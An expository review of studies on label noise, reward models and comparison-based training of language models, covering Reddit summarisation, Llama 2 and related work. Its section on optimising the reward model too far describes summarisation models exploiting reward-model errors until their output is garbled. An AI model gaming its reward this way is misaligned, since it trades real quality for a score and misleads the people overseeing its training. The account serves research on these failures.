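In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) compared the effects of wrong outputs and messy inputs by fine-tuning GPT-2, Qwen2 and Llama-2 on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples corrupted. Wrong outputs did the most damage. Typing and grammar mistakes in the inputs did little, and sometimes scores rose slightly. With 40% of the sentiment labels flipped, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, while typing mistakes at the same rate left it at 94.2%.

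Translation was much less affected. When Li and Sen replaced 40% of the reference translations with unrelated sentences, Llama-2's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference, fell only from 52.0 to 50.4. The theory of scattered errors predicts this, because unrelated sentences share no pattern that could compete with the right translation, whereas wrong sentiment labels all give the same alternative. The individual figures are unreliable, though. Llama-2 scored 79.0 on question answering with 20% of the answers wrong, 52.2 with 30% and 73.9 with 40%, so chance differences between runs must be large.

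In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) study how many wrong labels a model can tolerate. Their model, Laya, has about 395 million parameters and picks one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a support ticket. A language model wrote all 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test questions. Khan and Misri replaced some training labels, either with a random wrong option or with the wrong option that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one.

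| Wrong labels added | Accuracy | Average confidence in the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 93.5% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% | 71.2% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% | 53.8% |
| 20%, most confusable option | 79.4% | 72.2% |

Random errors in 10% of the labels did not detectably hurt performance, but Khan and Misri ran each error level only once, so they can't rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points. At 20%, they estimate that the 2,818 examples were as useful as about 1,100 correctly labelled ones when the errors were random, but only about 455 when the wrong label was the confusable option.

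Confidence fell faster than accuracy, as expected with cross-entropy loss. The loss may not be the only cause, because the wrong labels also affected the step that calibrates Laya's probabilities. Laya always chooses its most likely option, so its accuracy doesn't show most of the damage. With 40% of the labels wrong, a version that sampled its answers would be right at most 54% of the time.

The correction can also be matched to the type of error. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) used labels from large language models to train smaller models to mark names in text, such as those of people, places and drugs. In practice, the labels limited how well the smaller models performed. On OntoNotes, a standard data set, the labelling model scored 66.2 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed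 and false detections. A small model trained on its labels scored 65.5, compared with 82.0 for one trained on correct labels.

Labelling models in this task can miss names, mark words that are not names, give a name the wrong type, or mark only part of it. Merdjanovska and colleagues exclude a word from the loss when the small model disagrees with the word's label in a chosen way and its confidence is below a threshold. They set the threshold from the distribution of confidence scores, so the method needs no correct labels.

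On BC5CDR, a set of medical texts, missed names were the most common error. Dropping only the words that might be missed names raised average F1 from 69.6 to 70.7, while dropping every doubtful disagreement lowered it to 64.4. In one set of labels for Wikigold, a collection of Wikipedia text, 64% of the errors were false detections, and the variant that targeted those gained 4.6 points. In nine of twelve label sets, a variant that targeted the most common error did best. The method does not identify the most common error, so a developer has to check a sample of labels to choose the variant.

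### Errors where the model is already wrong

Khan and Misri also used a second language model, from a different family, to label their test questions. Its labels differed from the originals on 3.5% of them. Laya got 39.9% of these disputed questions wrong, compared with 12.2% of the others. Doubtful labels and model errors therefore tend to occur on the same inputs, at least when language models write the labels.

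Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2026), in *SIMIT*, give a measure of this overlap. Let L = 1 if a training label is wrong, and M = 1 if the model already gets that input wrong before training. The measure is

δ = P(L = 1 | M = 1) − P(L = 1 | M = 0)

Suppose that a model answers the ordinary questions in the worked example correctly but shares the misconceptions. The demonstrators' answers are wrong on 65% of the questions the model gets wrong and on 15% of those it gets right, so δ is 50 percentage points. If the same 20% of wrong answers were spread evenly over all the questions, they would be unrelated to the model's errors, so δ would be zero, and a vote could remove them all.

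The overlap matters especially for loss correction, because most corrections rely on disagreement between the label and the model. REALM gives a label little weight if the model assigns it low probability, the confidence loss from the previous section pulls the target towards the student's own answer, and Merdjanovska and colleagues drop only words where label and model differ. None of these methods detects a wrong label that the model also predicts. REALM gives such a label nearly full weight. On a four-option question, for example, w is 0.97 when β and the model's probability for the wrong answer are both 0.9.

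Kaya and colleagues studied a model that learns from its own labels, so their evidence is not about human annotators. The model, BAGEL-7B, answers questions about images. Three existing methods (TTRL, EMPO and TTRV) train it towards the answers it gives most often, and a fourth (SRLM) trains it towards the answers it rates as correct. In SIMIT, the model first generates a question and its answer, then an image to fit them. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged a sample of the resulting labels.

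| Method | Labels wrong overall | Wrong where the model was wrong | Wrong where the model was right | δ, in points | Average gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.0% | 61.5% | 21.7% | +39.9 | 0.6% |
| EMPO | 38.5% | 69.2% | 25.4% | +43.8 | 1.8% |
| TTRV | 35.2% | 85.0% | 5.9% | +79.1 | 2.1% |
| SRLM | 38.4% | 54.5% | 32.3% | +22.3 | 0.9% |
| SIMIT | 12.1% | 6.3% | 12.8% | −6.5 | 6.4% |

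BAGEL-7B often calls a question unanswerable when the image contains the answer, which shows how the overlap arises. On VizWiz, a set of questions about photographs taken by blind people, "unanswerable" was the most common answer in 99.2% of TTRL's training steps. Kaya and colleagues prove that, under an idealised form of this training on one question at a time, the most probable answer never changes, even if it is wrong.

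Kaya and colleagues argue that equal error rates can have different effects depending on where the errors fall. The logic is sound, but their results do not show that δ matters more than the overall error rate. SIMIT has both the lowest δ and by far the fewest wrong labels, so either could explain its larger gain. Among the other four, which have similar error rates, TTRV has the highest δ and the largest gain. The audit may also have been small. Its percentages fit a sample of 165 questions, in which case SIMIT's 6.3% would be one wrong label out of 16.

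### When the answer is free text

A transition matrix needs a fixed list of labels, and written answers don't come from one. Even if answers were only 20 words long and used a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be 10⁶⁰ possible answers, and the matrix would need a row and a column for each. A matrix for single words is feasible, but it doesn't describe errors in the answer as a whole, and a fluent false answer may be wrong only as a whole because each word is a sensible continuation of the words before it.

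REALM's assumption of an even guess doesn't apply to free text either, as Ghiasvand and colleagues acknowledge, because people who don't know an answer do not write random text. Voting also fails, because two good summaries of the same article will almost never match word for word, so a difference between two writers is not evidence that either is wrong. Developers who fine-tune on free text therefore tend to decide which examples to keep, or how much weight to give each one, instead of modelling the errors.

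In 2020, Kang and Hashimoto proposed loss truncation, which drops the training examples with the highest loss. The model first trains normally, so that it learns roughly what a good output looks like. Training then ignores a set fraction of examples, those to which the model gives the lowest probability. This applies the small-loss remedy for mislabelled images to text, and it needs no list of labels because a loss can be computed for any text. Like that remedy, it discards good examples that are unusual, and it also keeps common mistakes.

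In the worked example, the answers with the highest loss are the slips on ordinary questions, which are 13.5% of all answers. Dropping only these would raise a sampling model's score from 80% to 93.5%. Right answers to the misconception questions have the next highest loss, because most answers to those questions are wrong. If a developer knew that 20% of the answers were wrong and dropped the 20% with the highest loss, both groups would be removed and the model would score 90%, the same as if it always chose the most common answer.

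Filtering with an outside judgment avoids this problem, because the judge does not have to go by how common an answer is. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show what fine-tuning on the accepted examples achieves. Let R be 1 for an output that the filter accepts and 0 for any other, let p be the demonstrators' distribution, and let q be the model's. The share of the model's outputs that the filter would accept can be written as an average over demonstrations:

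J = E_q[ R ] = E_p[ (q/p) R ]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + ln u. Applying this to the ratio q/p gives

J ≥ E_p[ R ln q ] + a constant

Fine-tuning on filtered data maximises the first term on the right, the log-likelihood of the accepted demonstrations, and so raises a lower bound on the rate of accepted outputs. The bound is tight when the model matches the demonstrators and loosens as the two diverge. For example, where the model is five times as likely as the demonstrators to produce an output, the inequality replaces the ratio of 5 with about 2.6.

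Qin and Springenberg's importance-weighted fine-tuning keeps the bound tighter by multiplying each accepted example's term by r/p, where r is the example's probability under a recent version of the model and p is its probability under the demonstrators. In the ideal case, ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted examples reproduces the demonstrators' mixture of acceptable answers, while the weighted version preserves the proportions in which the model already produces them. The weighted version therefore puts less weight on accepted examples that the model would rarely produce, somewhat as loss truncation does. For human writers, p is unknown and must be estimated with a model fitted to their text.

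In experiments, the weighted version outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same curated data and scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, and 64.1% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The comparison shows that weighting makes better use of the data, but not that the model outperformed whoever wrote the solutions.

### Comparison with the best annotator

None of the experiments with a fixed list of labels shows a model outperforming its best annotator. In REALM's simulations, the best annotator was right 90% of the time, and no model reached that score, even when trained on correct labels. On film reviews, the best worker was 98% accurate, while the largest model had the highest model score, 91.7%. REALM's likelihood does not rule out a model outperforming its best annotator, since it can remove independent errors that even the best annotator makes, but these models were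 too weak to test this.

In the entity-recognition study, the small models usually scored lower than the labels they learned from. For eight of nine label sets drawn from three of the data sets, the best corrected model had a lower F1 score on new texts than the labels had on the training texts. Khan and Misri's design cannot show a model outperforming its labels, because it counts the labelling model's answers as correct.

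Filtering can make a model more accurate than its best demonstrator. In the worked example, a filter that accepted only right answers would keep 80% of the data, including right answers to every misconception question. A model trained on that data could score 100%, and the extra accuracy would come entirely from the filter. If the filter instead followed the demonstrators' majority opinion, the model's score would fall back to 90%.

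## Reddit summaries, written and compared

Voting fails on free text, but it works when people compare two summaries instead of writing their own, because there are only two possible answers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a study from OpenAI, used both human-written summaries and human comparisons for one task, summarising posts from the discussion site Reddit. Its models, relatives of GPT-3, are long outdated, but the study is still useful because it directly compares demonstrations with comparative feedback.

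### Why likelihood is a poor target

Reddit users often add a short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read", to a long post. The researchers collected 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These summaries are the demonstrations, and the users who wrote them are the demonstrators.

Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why a model trained to assign high probability to human-written summaries may still write poor ones. First, the loss treats important and unimportant errors alike. If a post is plainly about a sister and the model splits its probability evenly between "sister" and "brother", its loss on that word is 0.69, the same as if it had split its probability between "big" and "large". Second, the model has to give some probability to every demonstration, including the bad ones. Third, during training the model predicts each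 word from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text, which may contain mistakes unlike anything in the training data.

Noisy-label theory deals only with the second of these problems. A data set of flawless summaries would still leave the other two.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The researchers first fine-tuned pretrained models on the posters' summaries, which gave them imitation models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They then trained two further models, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, in three steps:

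1. Paid raters read a post and two summaries of it, and chose the better one. The summaries came from the posters, the imitation models and earlier versions of the trained models. This produced 64,832 comparisons.
2. A reward model learned to predict the raters' choices.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the imitation model so that its summaries scored higher under the reward model.

The reward model reads a post x and a summary y and produces a single number, r(x, y). Its loss is

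L(r) = E[ −ln σ( r(x, better) − r(x, worse) ) ]

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means that either summary is equally likely to win, and a gap of 1 means that the higher-scoring one should win 73% of the time.

Training the reward model is imitation training again, with the raters' choices as the demonstrations. If 70% of raters would prefer one summary to another, the loss is lowest when the two summaries' scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, so the reward model reproduces the raters' disagreements just as an imitation model reproduces the writers'. But the next step pushes the summarization model towards the higher score even when the majority is narrow. Like low-temperature sampling, this works as a majority vote, but over judgments instead of texts. The raters did make independent errors that such a vote could remove. On pairs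 that several raters had judged, a single rater agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 77% of the time.

Reinforcement learning does not maximise r alone. Write π₀ for the imitation model and π for the model in training. The full reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the imitation model. It keeps the outputs varied, and it keeps them close to the kind of summary that the reward model has learned to judge. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π₀. The model that maximises the average of R is

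π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )

because that average equals a constant minus β KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π = π*. The demonstrations therefore supply the starting probabilities, and the comparisons reweight them.

The coefficient β controls how strongly training penalizes the model for diverging from its imitation model, and the researchers set it to 0.05. If one summary scores 0.5 higher than another, a gap at which 62% of raters would prefer it, the ideal solution multiplies its odds against the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The finished 6.7-billion-parameter model had a divergence of 14 from its imitation model, so it typically gave its own summaries about a million times the probability that the imitation model gave them.

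### Raters' preferences

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter comparison-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation model ten times its size. The 6.7-billion-parameter comparison-trained model did better still. Its summaries were longer than the posters', and raters tended to favour longer summaries, but its preference rate was still about 65% after adjusting for length. Length explained about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

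Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons, 20% of the imitation model's and 23% of those written by the posters. The largest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

Later studies found similar gains with open models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the procedure on several sizes of Pythia, a family of language models. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports that comparison-trained models, as judged by GPT-4, beat imitation models 70.4% of the time with Pythia-2.8B and 68.4% with Llama-2-7B.

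The human standard in the OpenAI study is the average demonstrator, since each post has one summary, written by the person who wrote the post. A perfect imitator that sampled its outputs would win 50% of the time. The 13-billion imitation model was still below that level, so the demonstrators' skill was not yet limiting it. Of the 18 points between 43% and 61%, the first seven only bring the model up to the average poster's level, and the other eleven take it above that level.

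Posters and raters also had different aims. The researchers wanted summaries that would convey the post to someone who could not read it, whereas posters were writing for people who could read the whole post. Many posters would therefore reasonably leave out background, which a rater would count as a fault. In one sample, a young man asks whether the girl he has been seeing considers them a couple. The 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model only repeated the title of his post and scored 2 out of 7, while the comparison-trained model mentioned their three dates, his doubts and his question, and scored 7.

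### Denoising at temperature zero

Stiennon and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, after finding that very low temperatures gave the best summaries. The imitation models' 43% therefore already includes the benefit of denoising through low-temperature sampling, which let ChessFormer outplay its demonstrators. Denoising cannot explain the comparison-trained models' lead.

Denoising works when the more probable of two outputs is usually the better one. The study tests this directly. Raters compared pairs of summaries that a single model had written at temperature 0.7, and the researchers calculated how often each of several rules would have picked the same summary as the rater. The figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50.

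| Model that wrote both summaries | More probable under the 6.7B imitation model | Longer | Higher score from the 6.7B reward model | Another rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B imitation | 61.9 | 54.4 | 70.8 | 68.6 |
| 6.7B imitation | 54.3 | 56.9 | 69.7 | 70.8 |
| 6.7B comparison-trained | 47.3 | 55.8 | 62.3 | 60.4 |

Probability gave some indication of the quality of the weakest model's summaries, perhaps because it helped identify garbled ones. It did slightly worse than always choosing the longer summary when applied to the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model's summaries, and it was no help with the best model's. The reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater did.

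Length is part of the reason. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so each additional token lowers it. In pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation model, the shorter one was more probable about 74% of the time, while raters leaned towards the longer one. Good summaries can also be worded in many ways, which divides the probability among them, while the probability of a stock phrase or a repeated title is concentrated in one wording.

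Denoising may have done more on news articles. The reference summaries in CNN/DM, a standard dataset of news stories, are the "highlights" that news sites print beside an article. Raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7, and gave 5.92 to summaries of similar length by T5, an 11-billion-parameter imitation model run at low temperature so that it produced high-probability text. The researchers examined 20 articles for which raters had much preferred the story's first three sentences to the highlights, and in 10 of them the highlights contained information missing from the article. A model that writes only what is likely will mostly omit such additions, because nothing in the article predicts them. T5 did copy far more of the article than the highlights did. But the researchers' own 6.7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on the highlights, scored only 5.40, so low temperature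 was not enough by itself to beat even weak demonstrations.

### Optimising the reward model too far

The reward model is only an estimate of what raters prefer. To test how far they could rely on it, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using different values of β, and had raters compare the results with the posters' summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased, raters preferred them less often even though the reward model predicted further gains, and eventually higher scores corresponded to worse summaries.

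By the time the divergence from the imitation model reached 250, the outputs were barely English. The summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of unrelated posts also contained the misspelling "postponees", and several ended with "pls halp". The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

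One can think of a summary's score as its true quality plus an error. The errors are modest on summaries like those in the comparisons. But a search for the highest score among all possible texts finds texts with large positive errors, and these are mostly unlike anything the raters saw. Tests of the reward models found such errors. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model preferred the altered version about two thirds of the time. A similar error could have produced the pleas for help. The reward models also favoured length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about three quarters of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only about two thirds of the time.

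ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the poster's own summary, was a worse way to choose summaries than a reward model. The researchers drew many summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model and kept the one with the highest score, using either ROUGE or the reward model. As the number of candidates grew, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level with ROUGE, so choosing summaries that more closely resembled the posters' soon stopped improving quality.

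### The worked example with comparisons

Suppose raters choose between a right and a wrong answer to each question in the worked example. On ordinary questions, they choose the right answer 85% of the time, as often as the demonstrators wrote it. Let m be the chance that they choose the right answer on a misconception question.

With no drift penalty, the best-scoring model always gives the answer that most raters prefer. It scores 100% if m is above one half and 90% if m is below one half, the same as a model that uses no comparisons and always gives the demonstrators' most common answer.

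With the penalty, the formula for π* gives

odds of the right answer = demonstrators' odds × ( m/(1 − m) )^(1/β)

and the demonstrators' odds on a misconception question are 0.35/0.65, or 0.54. The table shows the results when the model samples its answers.

| Raters right on misconceptions (m) | β | Model right on misconceptions | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1 | 40% | 91.3% |
| 55% | 0.05 | 97% | 99.7% |
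| 45% | 1 | 31% | 90.3% |
| 45% | 0.05 | 1% | 90.1% |

With a small β, the model almost always gives the answer that a slight majority of raters prefer, even when that answer is wrong. When 45% of raters choose the right answer, strong optimisation lowers accuracy on the misconception questions from 35% in the initial imitation model to 1%.

For m to pass one half, about 23% of the people who would have written the wrong answer must choose the right one when they see it, assuming nobody switches the other way. If the answers are just "yes" and "no", there is little reason to expect this, because the demonstrators already knew both possible answers. It is more plausible when each answer comes with its reasons, or when people would recognise the right answer but not think of it themselves.

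### Training on refined summaries

A comparison records which summary a person prefers, but not what is wrong with the other one. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, collected that information in words. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model summarises a post.
2. A person writes a comment on the summary's shortcomings.
3. The language model rewrites the summary several times using the comment, and a program selects one of these refinements.
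4. The researchers fine-tune a model on the selected refinements with the ordinary imitation loss.

The demonstrations therefore come from a model, and people supply only the criticism. The third step needs a capable model. When the researchers asked GPT-3 models to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got it exactly right 38.5% of the time, and the next largest did so 8.7% of the time.

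GPT-3 fine-tuned using comments on just 100 posts wrote summaries that people preferred to the Reddit posters' own 51% of the time. When it was fine-tuned on the unrefined summaries instead, people preferred its summaries 44% of the time. The test used 100 posts and each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

In a later, larger study, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to comment on summaries of 5,000 posts and to write an ideal summary of each post. They could then compare refined model summaries with good human ones as training data. The table's second column gives the quality of the data, and the last two give the quality of the model trained on it, in two separate evaluations.

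| Training data | Data preferred to unrefined summaries | Model preferred to annotators, first evaluation | Second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrefined model summaries | – | 27.3% | – |
| Refined model summaries | 69.1% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Annotators' summaries | 83.2% | 28.9% | 35.4% |

The annotators' summaries were clearly better than the refinements, but the model trained on the annotators' summaries did slightly worse than the one trained on refinements. The 2.4-point gap is only about one standard error and nearly disappeared in the second evaluation, so it is weak evidence that refinements make better training data. There is much stronger evidence that training on the annotators' better summaries did not produce a better model.

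A model that imitated the annotators perfectly would win 50% of the time, so both models were well short of a ceiling set by the average annotator. The researchers also sampled at a temperature of 1 and excluded only the least likely words, which removed most of the benefit of denoising.

Scheurer and colleagues suggest that the model could approximate the refinements more closely than the annotators' summaries. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3's average loss was 1.37 on the refinements and 1.61 on the annotators' summaries, and the fine-tuned models showed a similar difference. But text from a single model probably varies less than text from 31 annotators, and that alone would lower the loss on the refinements, even if the model imitated both equally well. Unexpectedly, fine-tuning on refinements moved GPT-3 further from its original behaviour than fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries did,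 although the refinements were already more like its own writing.

Adding comparisons helped much more than changing the demonstrations. The annotators had also compared 5,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. When the model trained on refinements wrote 64 summaries of each post and the reward model chose one, people preferred the result to the annotators' summaries 50.8% of the time, up from 36.0%.

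These results also show that whether a model seems "human-level" depends on whose summaries it is compared with. People preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit posters' 72% of the time. In the first study, a model trained on 100 refinements matched the posters. In the second, a model trained on 100 refinements beat the annotators only 19.6% of the time. The studies also differed in their comments and selection method, but the annotators' better summaries probably explain much of the drop.

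### Demonstrations and comparisons on one budget

Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of raters' time. They did not test the effect of spending the same hours on writing better summaries, because they thought it too expensive. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, later divided fixed budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples between demonstrations and comparisons. For summarisation, they used the posters' summaries as demonstrations, along with the OpenAI comparisons. They trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model.

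Below 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. With more examples, the best mixtures were mostly comparisons. On summarisation, a model trained on 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as one trained on 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. Comparisons still needed some demonstrations to build on, and smaller models trained without any demonstrations improved little or not at all.

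Raghavendra and colleagues counted a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive in this test. Annotators in the 2023 study took 195.5 seconds on average to write a summary and 61.5 seconds to compare two, so 1,000 demonstrations would take as long as about 3,200 comparisons, and the test understates the advantage of comparisons. But its demonstrations were summaries written by the posters, and the paid annotators easily wrote better ones, so the test does not show how well a model would do with thousands of carefully written summaries.

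Comparisons may also be more useful with a reward model than without one, which is surprising because a reward model contains no information that was not in the comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training through a reward model and training directly on the comparisons lead to the same result under idealised conditions, including equally flexible reward models and writers. They then tested both methods on the Reddit task with Pythia models, starting from the same imitation model and using the same comparisons. One version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the other, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and the writer trained on the best and worst of them. The second version did better, with GPT-4o as judge. The same procedure also improved models that had already trained directly on the comparisons,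 without any new human data.

Nearly tripling the number of posts in the second version made almost no difference, so the quantity of new summaries does not seem to be the reason. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a rule for judging summaries is simpler than a rule for writing them, so it takes fewer comparisons to learn. Reinforcement learning would then only have to search among the models that write the best summaries according to some simple rule. In support, they found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries selected them almost as well as one of the same size, and that a much larger one did no better.

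## Chat and medical answers that human writers stopped improving

Unlike the Reddit users whose summaries served as demonstrations, the people Meta paid in 2023 were deliberately writing training data for its chatbot, Llama 2-Chat. OpenAI later had physicians write answers to health questions. In both cases, people soon had trouble writing better answers than the models, though only OpenAI measured this carefully.

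### Meta's switch to comparisons

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta trained a family of language models, now long outdated, with up to 70 billion parameters. Meta had millions of examples for imitation training from other groups' data sets, but results improved notably when it set these aside and used a much smaller number of better examples, in which hired annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer. The quality of the writing still mattered, and data from different vendors produced markedly different models.

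The researchers then compared 180 of the annotators' examples with answers from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised that the model's answers were often competitive. They stopped at 27,540 written examples and switched to collecting comparisons, eventually gathering 1,418,091. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model, chose one, and recorded how much better it was. The researchers collected new batches weekly, using answers from the latest models, to keep the reward model accurate on those answers.

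For the early comparison-trained versions, the researchers had the model write several answers to each prompt, then fine-tuned it on the answer the reward model scored highest. This is still imitation training, unlike the reinforcement learning used for the Reddit summaries, but the model writes the demonstrations and the reward model selects them based on people's preferences.

Selection can lift a model above its writers. Suppose the annotators' answers have an average quality of 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and a model imitates them perfectly. If the model writes ten answers to each prompt and a perfect judge picks the best, the chosen answers average about 75. If the judge can identify the better of two answers only two thirds of the time, its choices from the ten still average about 68, assuming quality and the judge's errors both follow a normal distribution. Fine-tuning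 on those choices makes 68 the new starting point. The judge never has to write a 68-point answer, but the model has to produce some, which it can do because it learned the variation in its annotators' answers.

### What Meta measured and what it asserted

Under the heading "Beyond Human Supervision", Touvron and colleagues explain why they think comparisons worked so well. Even skilled annotators vary widely in how they write, and a model that imitates them also learns from their worst work. It also can't perform better than the most skilled annotators. But people can judge answers that are better than any they could write, just as people who can't paint can still criticise paintings.

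The point about bad examples follows from the training loss. The cap is less clear, because a model that samples should only match the average annotator, while one run at low temperature may beat even the best. Touvron and colleagues tested neither prediction. The only comparison they report between the model and its annotators is the check of 180 examples, and they do not say how often the model won or what criteria they used. "Often competitive" would also describe a model somewhat worse than its average annotator. They do not report how the model changed with the number of written examples, so they do not show that its performance had stopped improving.

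Meta's researchers describe comparisons as "arguably" more consistent than writing, but they did not measure the consistency of the writing. Their comparisons were far from consistent. When three raters judged the helpfulness of competing chatbots, their agreement was between 0.37 and 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement. On Meta's own test set, the helpfulness reward model matched 63% of annotators' choices. It matched 81% when annotators had called one answer significantly better and 55% when they saw almost no difference.

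Meta also collected 51 comparisons for every written example. When Scheurer and colleagues hired annotators to summarise Reddit posts, a comparison took about a third as long as writing a summary. If the same was true for Meta, it spent about 16 times as many hours on comparisons as on writing. The finished chatbot won 36% of its contests with the ChatGPT of the time and tied another 31.5%. This shows that a very large number of comparisons can produce a good chatbot, but not that the same hours of careful writing would have produced a worse one.

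Meta's measurements of variety are more informative. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts at a range of temperatures. After comparison training, the answers to each factual prompt were much alike even at high temperatures, while the answers to creative prompts still varied. Unlike lowering the temperature, comparison training seems to reduce variety mainly where variety is likely to mean error, though twenty prompts are a small test.

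There is also a proof that varied demonstrations make imitation harder. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) shows that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from an expert's solutions, without a signal of which are good, falls short by an amount proportional to

σ / √n

where n is the number of demonstrations and σ measures how much the expert's solutions vary. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), which applies the result to a system that chooses among proposed actions, adds that with a verifier the shortfall shrinks as 1/n. A hundred times as much data would then reduce it by a factor of 100, compared with 10 for imitation. On this account, varied writers slow imitation down. They do not impose a permanent cap.

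### Ranked quality and right-or-wrong answers

Two years before Llama 2, researchers at Anthropic found that the advantage of training on comparisons depends on the task. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues used nine data sets and models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They turned each data set into pairs of a better and a worse text, then trained an imitation model on only the better texts and a preference model, also called a reward model, on the pairs. They tested how well each model could pick out good texts, using the imitation model's average log-probability per token as its score.

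Three of the nine data sets were classed as ranked, meaning that quality comes in degrees. These covered the Reddit summaries, sensible continuations of a described event, and how pleasant a situation would be. Preference models were much more accurate on all three, and their lead often grew with model size. The other six covered questions with right and wrong answers, such as whether a computer program passes its tests or whether an action is morally acceptable. The two methods performed about equally on these.

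For the programming experiment, Askell and colleagues collected about 500,000 Python functions that came with tests, had models write new versions of them, and ran the tests to sort the correct versions from the incorrect ones. They trained one model to imitate the correct versions and another to prefer correct versions to incorrect ones. Each model then ranked 100 new attempts at functions it had not seen. The two models' top choices were correct about equally often.

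Askell and colleagues give a plausible reason for the difference. When quality comes in degrees, a developer using imitation must either train on only the best examples, which are few, or include many mediocre ones. Comparing a mediocre answer with a bad one is still useful, because it doesn't teach the model to copy the mediocre answer. When answers are either right or wrong, every right answer is fit to copy, and comparing it with a wrong one adds little.

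This limits Meta's claim. Most requests to a chatbot have better and worse answers, so comparisons should help there. But Meta's human evaluation included no coding or reasoning prompts, the kind of task on which Askell and colleagues found no advantage from comparisons. Their result is also limited, because the imitation models on right-or-wrong tasks learned only from right answers, which removed the demonstrators' errors. The experiment shows that comparisons add little to correct demonstrations, but it didn't test how much they add to faulty ones.

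The division into two kinds of task is also imperfect. In HellaSwag, the data set of event continuations, each question has one option marked as correct, and the imitation model trained only on those options. Mediocre examples should therefore not have held it back, yet the preference model still did far better. On programming, the imitation model may have done unusually well because it had already seen a great deal of Python. Askell and colleagues note that similar experiments on mathematics problems, with thousands of times less data, had produced different results. All these tests measure how well a model selects texts. Askell and colleagues expected better selection to lead to better writing after reinforcement learning, but did not test this here.

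### Whether judging is easier than writing

A core intuition in Lambert's *Preference Data* is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct in any absolute sense. Annotators can therefore provide useful comparisons without knowing the best answer, as long as they can tell which of two answers is better.

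Some problems in computer science are easier to check than to solve. A Hamiltonian cycle, for example, is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but no fast general method is known for finding one. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes language models trained to judge such routes by the probability they gave to each one. The models learned to judge proposed routes accurately but could not produce valid ones. A model can therefore learn to judge answers without learning to write them, even when it uses the same probabilities for both.

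That finding complicates the explanation Swamy and colleagues favour, that separate reward models succeed because a rule for judging is simpler to learn than a rule for writing. If a model trained directly on comparisons can also learn to judge without learning to write, it does not necessarily face the harder task. So even if judging is easier to learn than writing, that may not be why reward models help.

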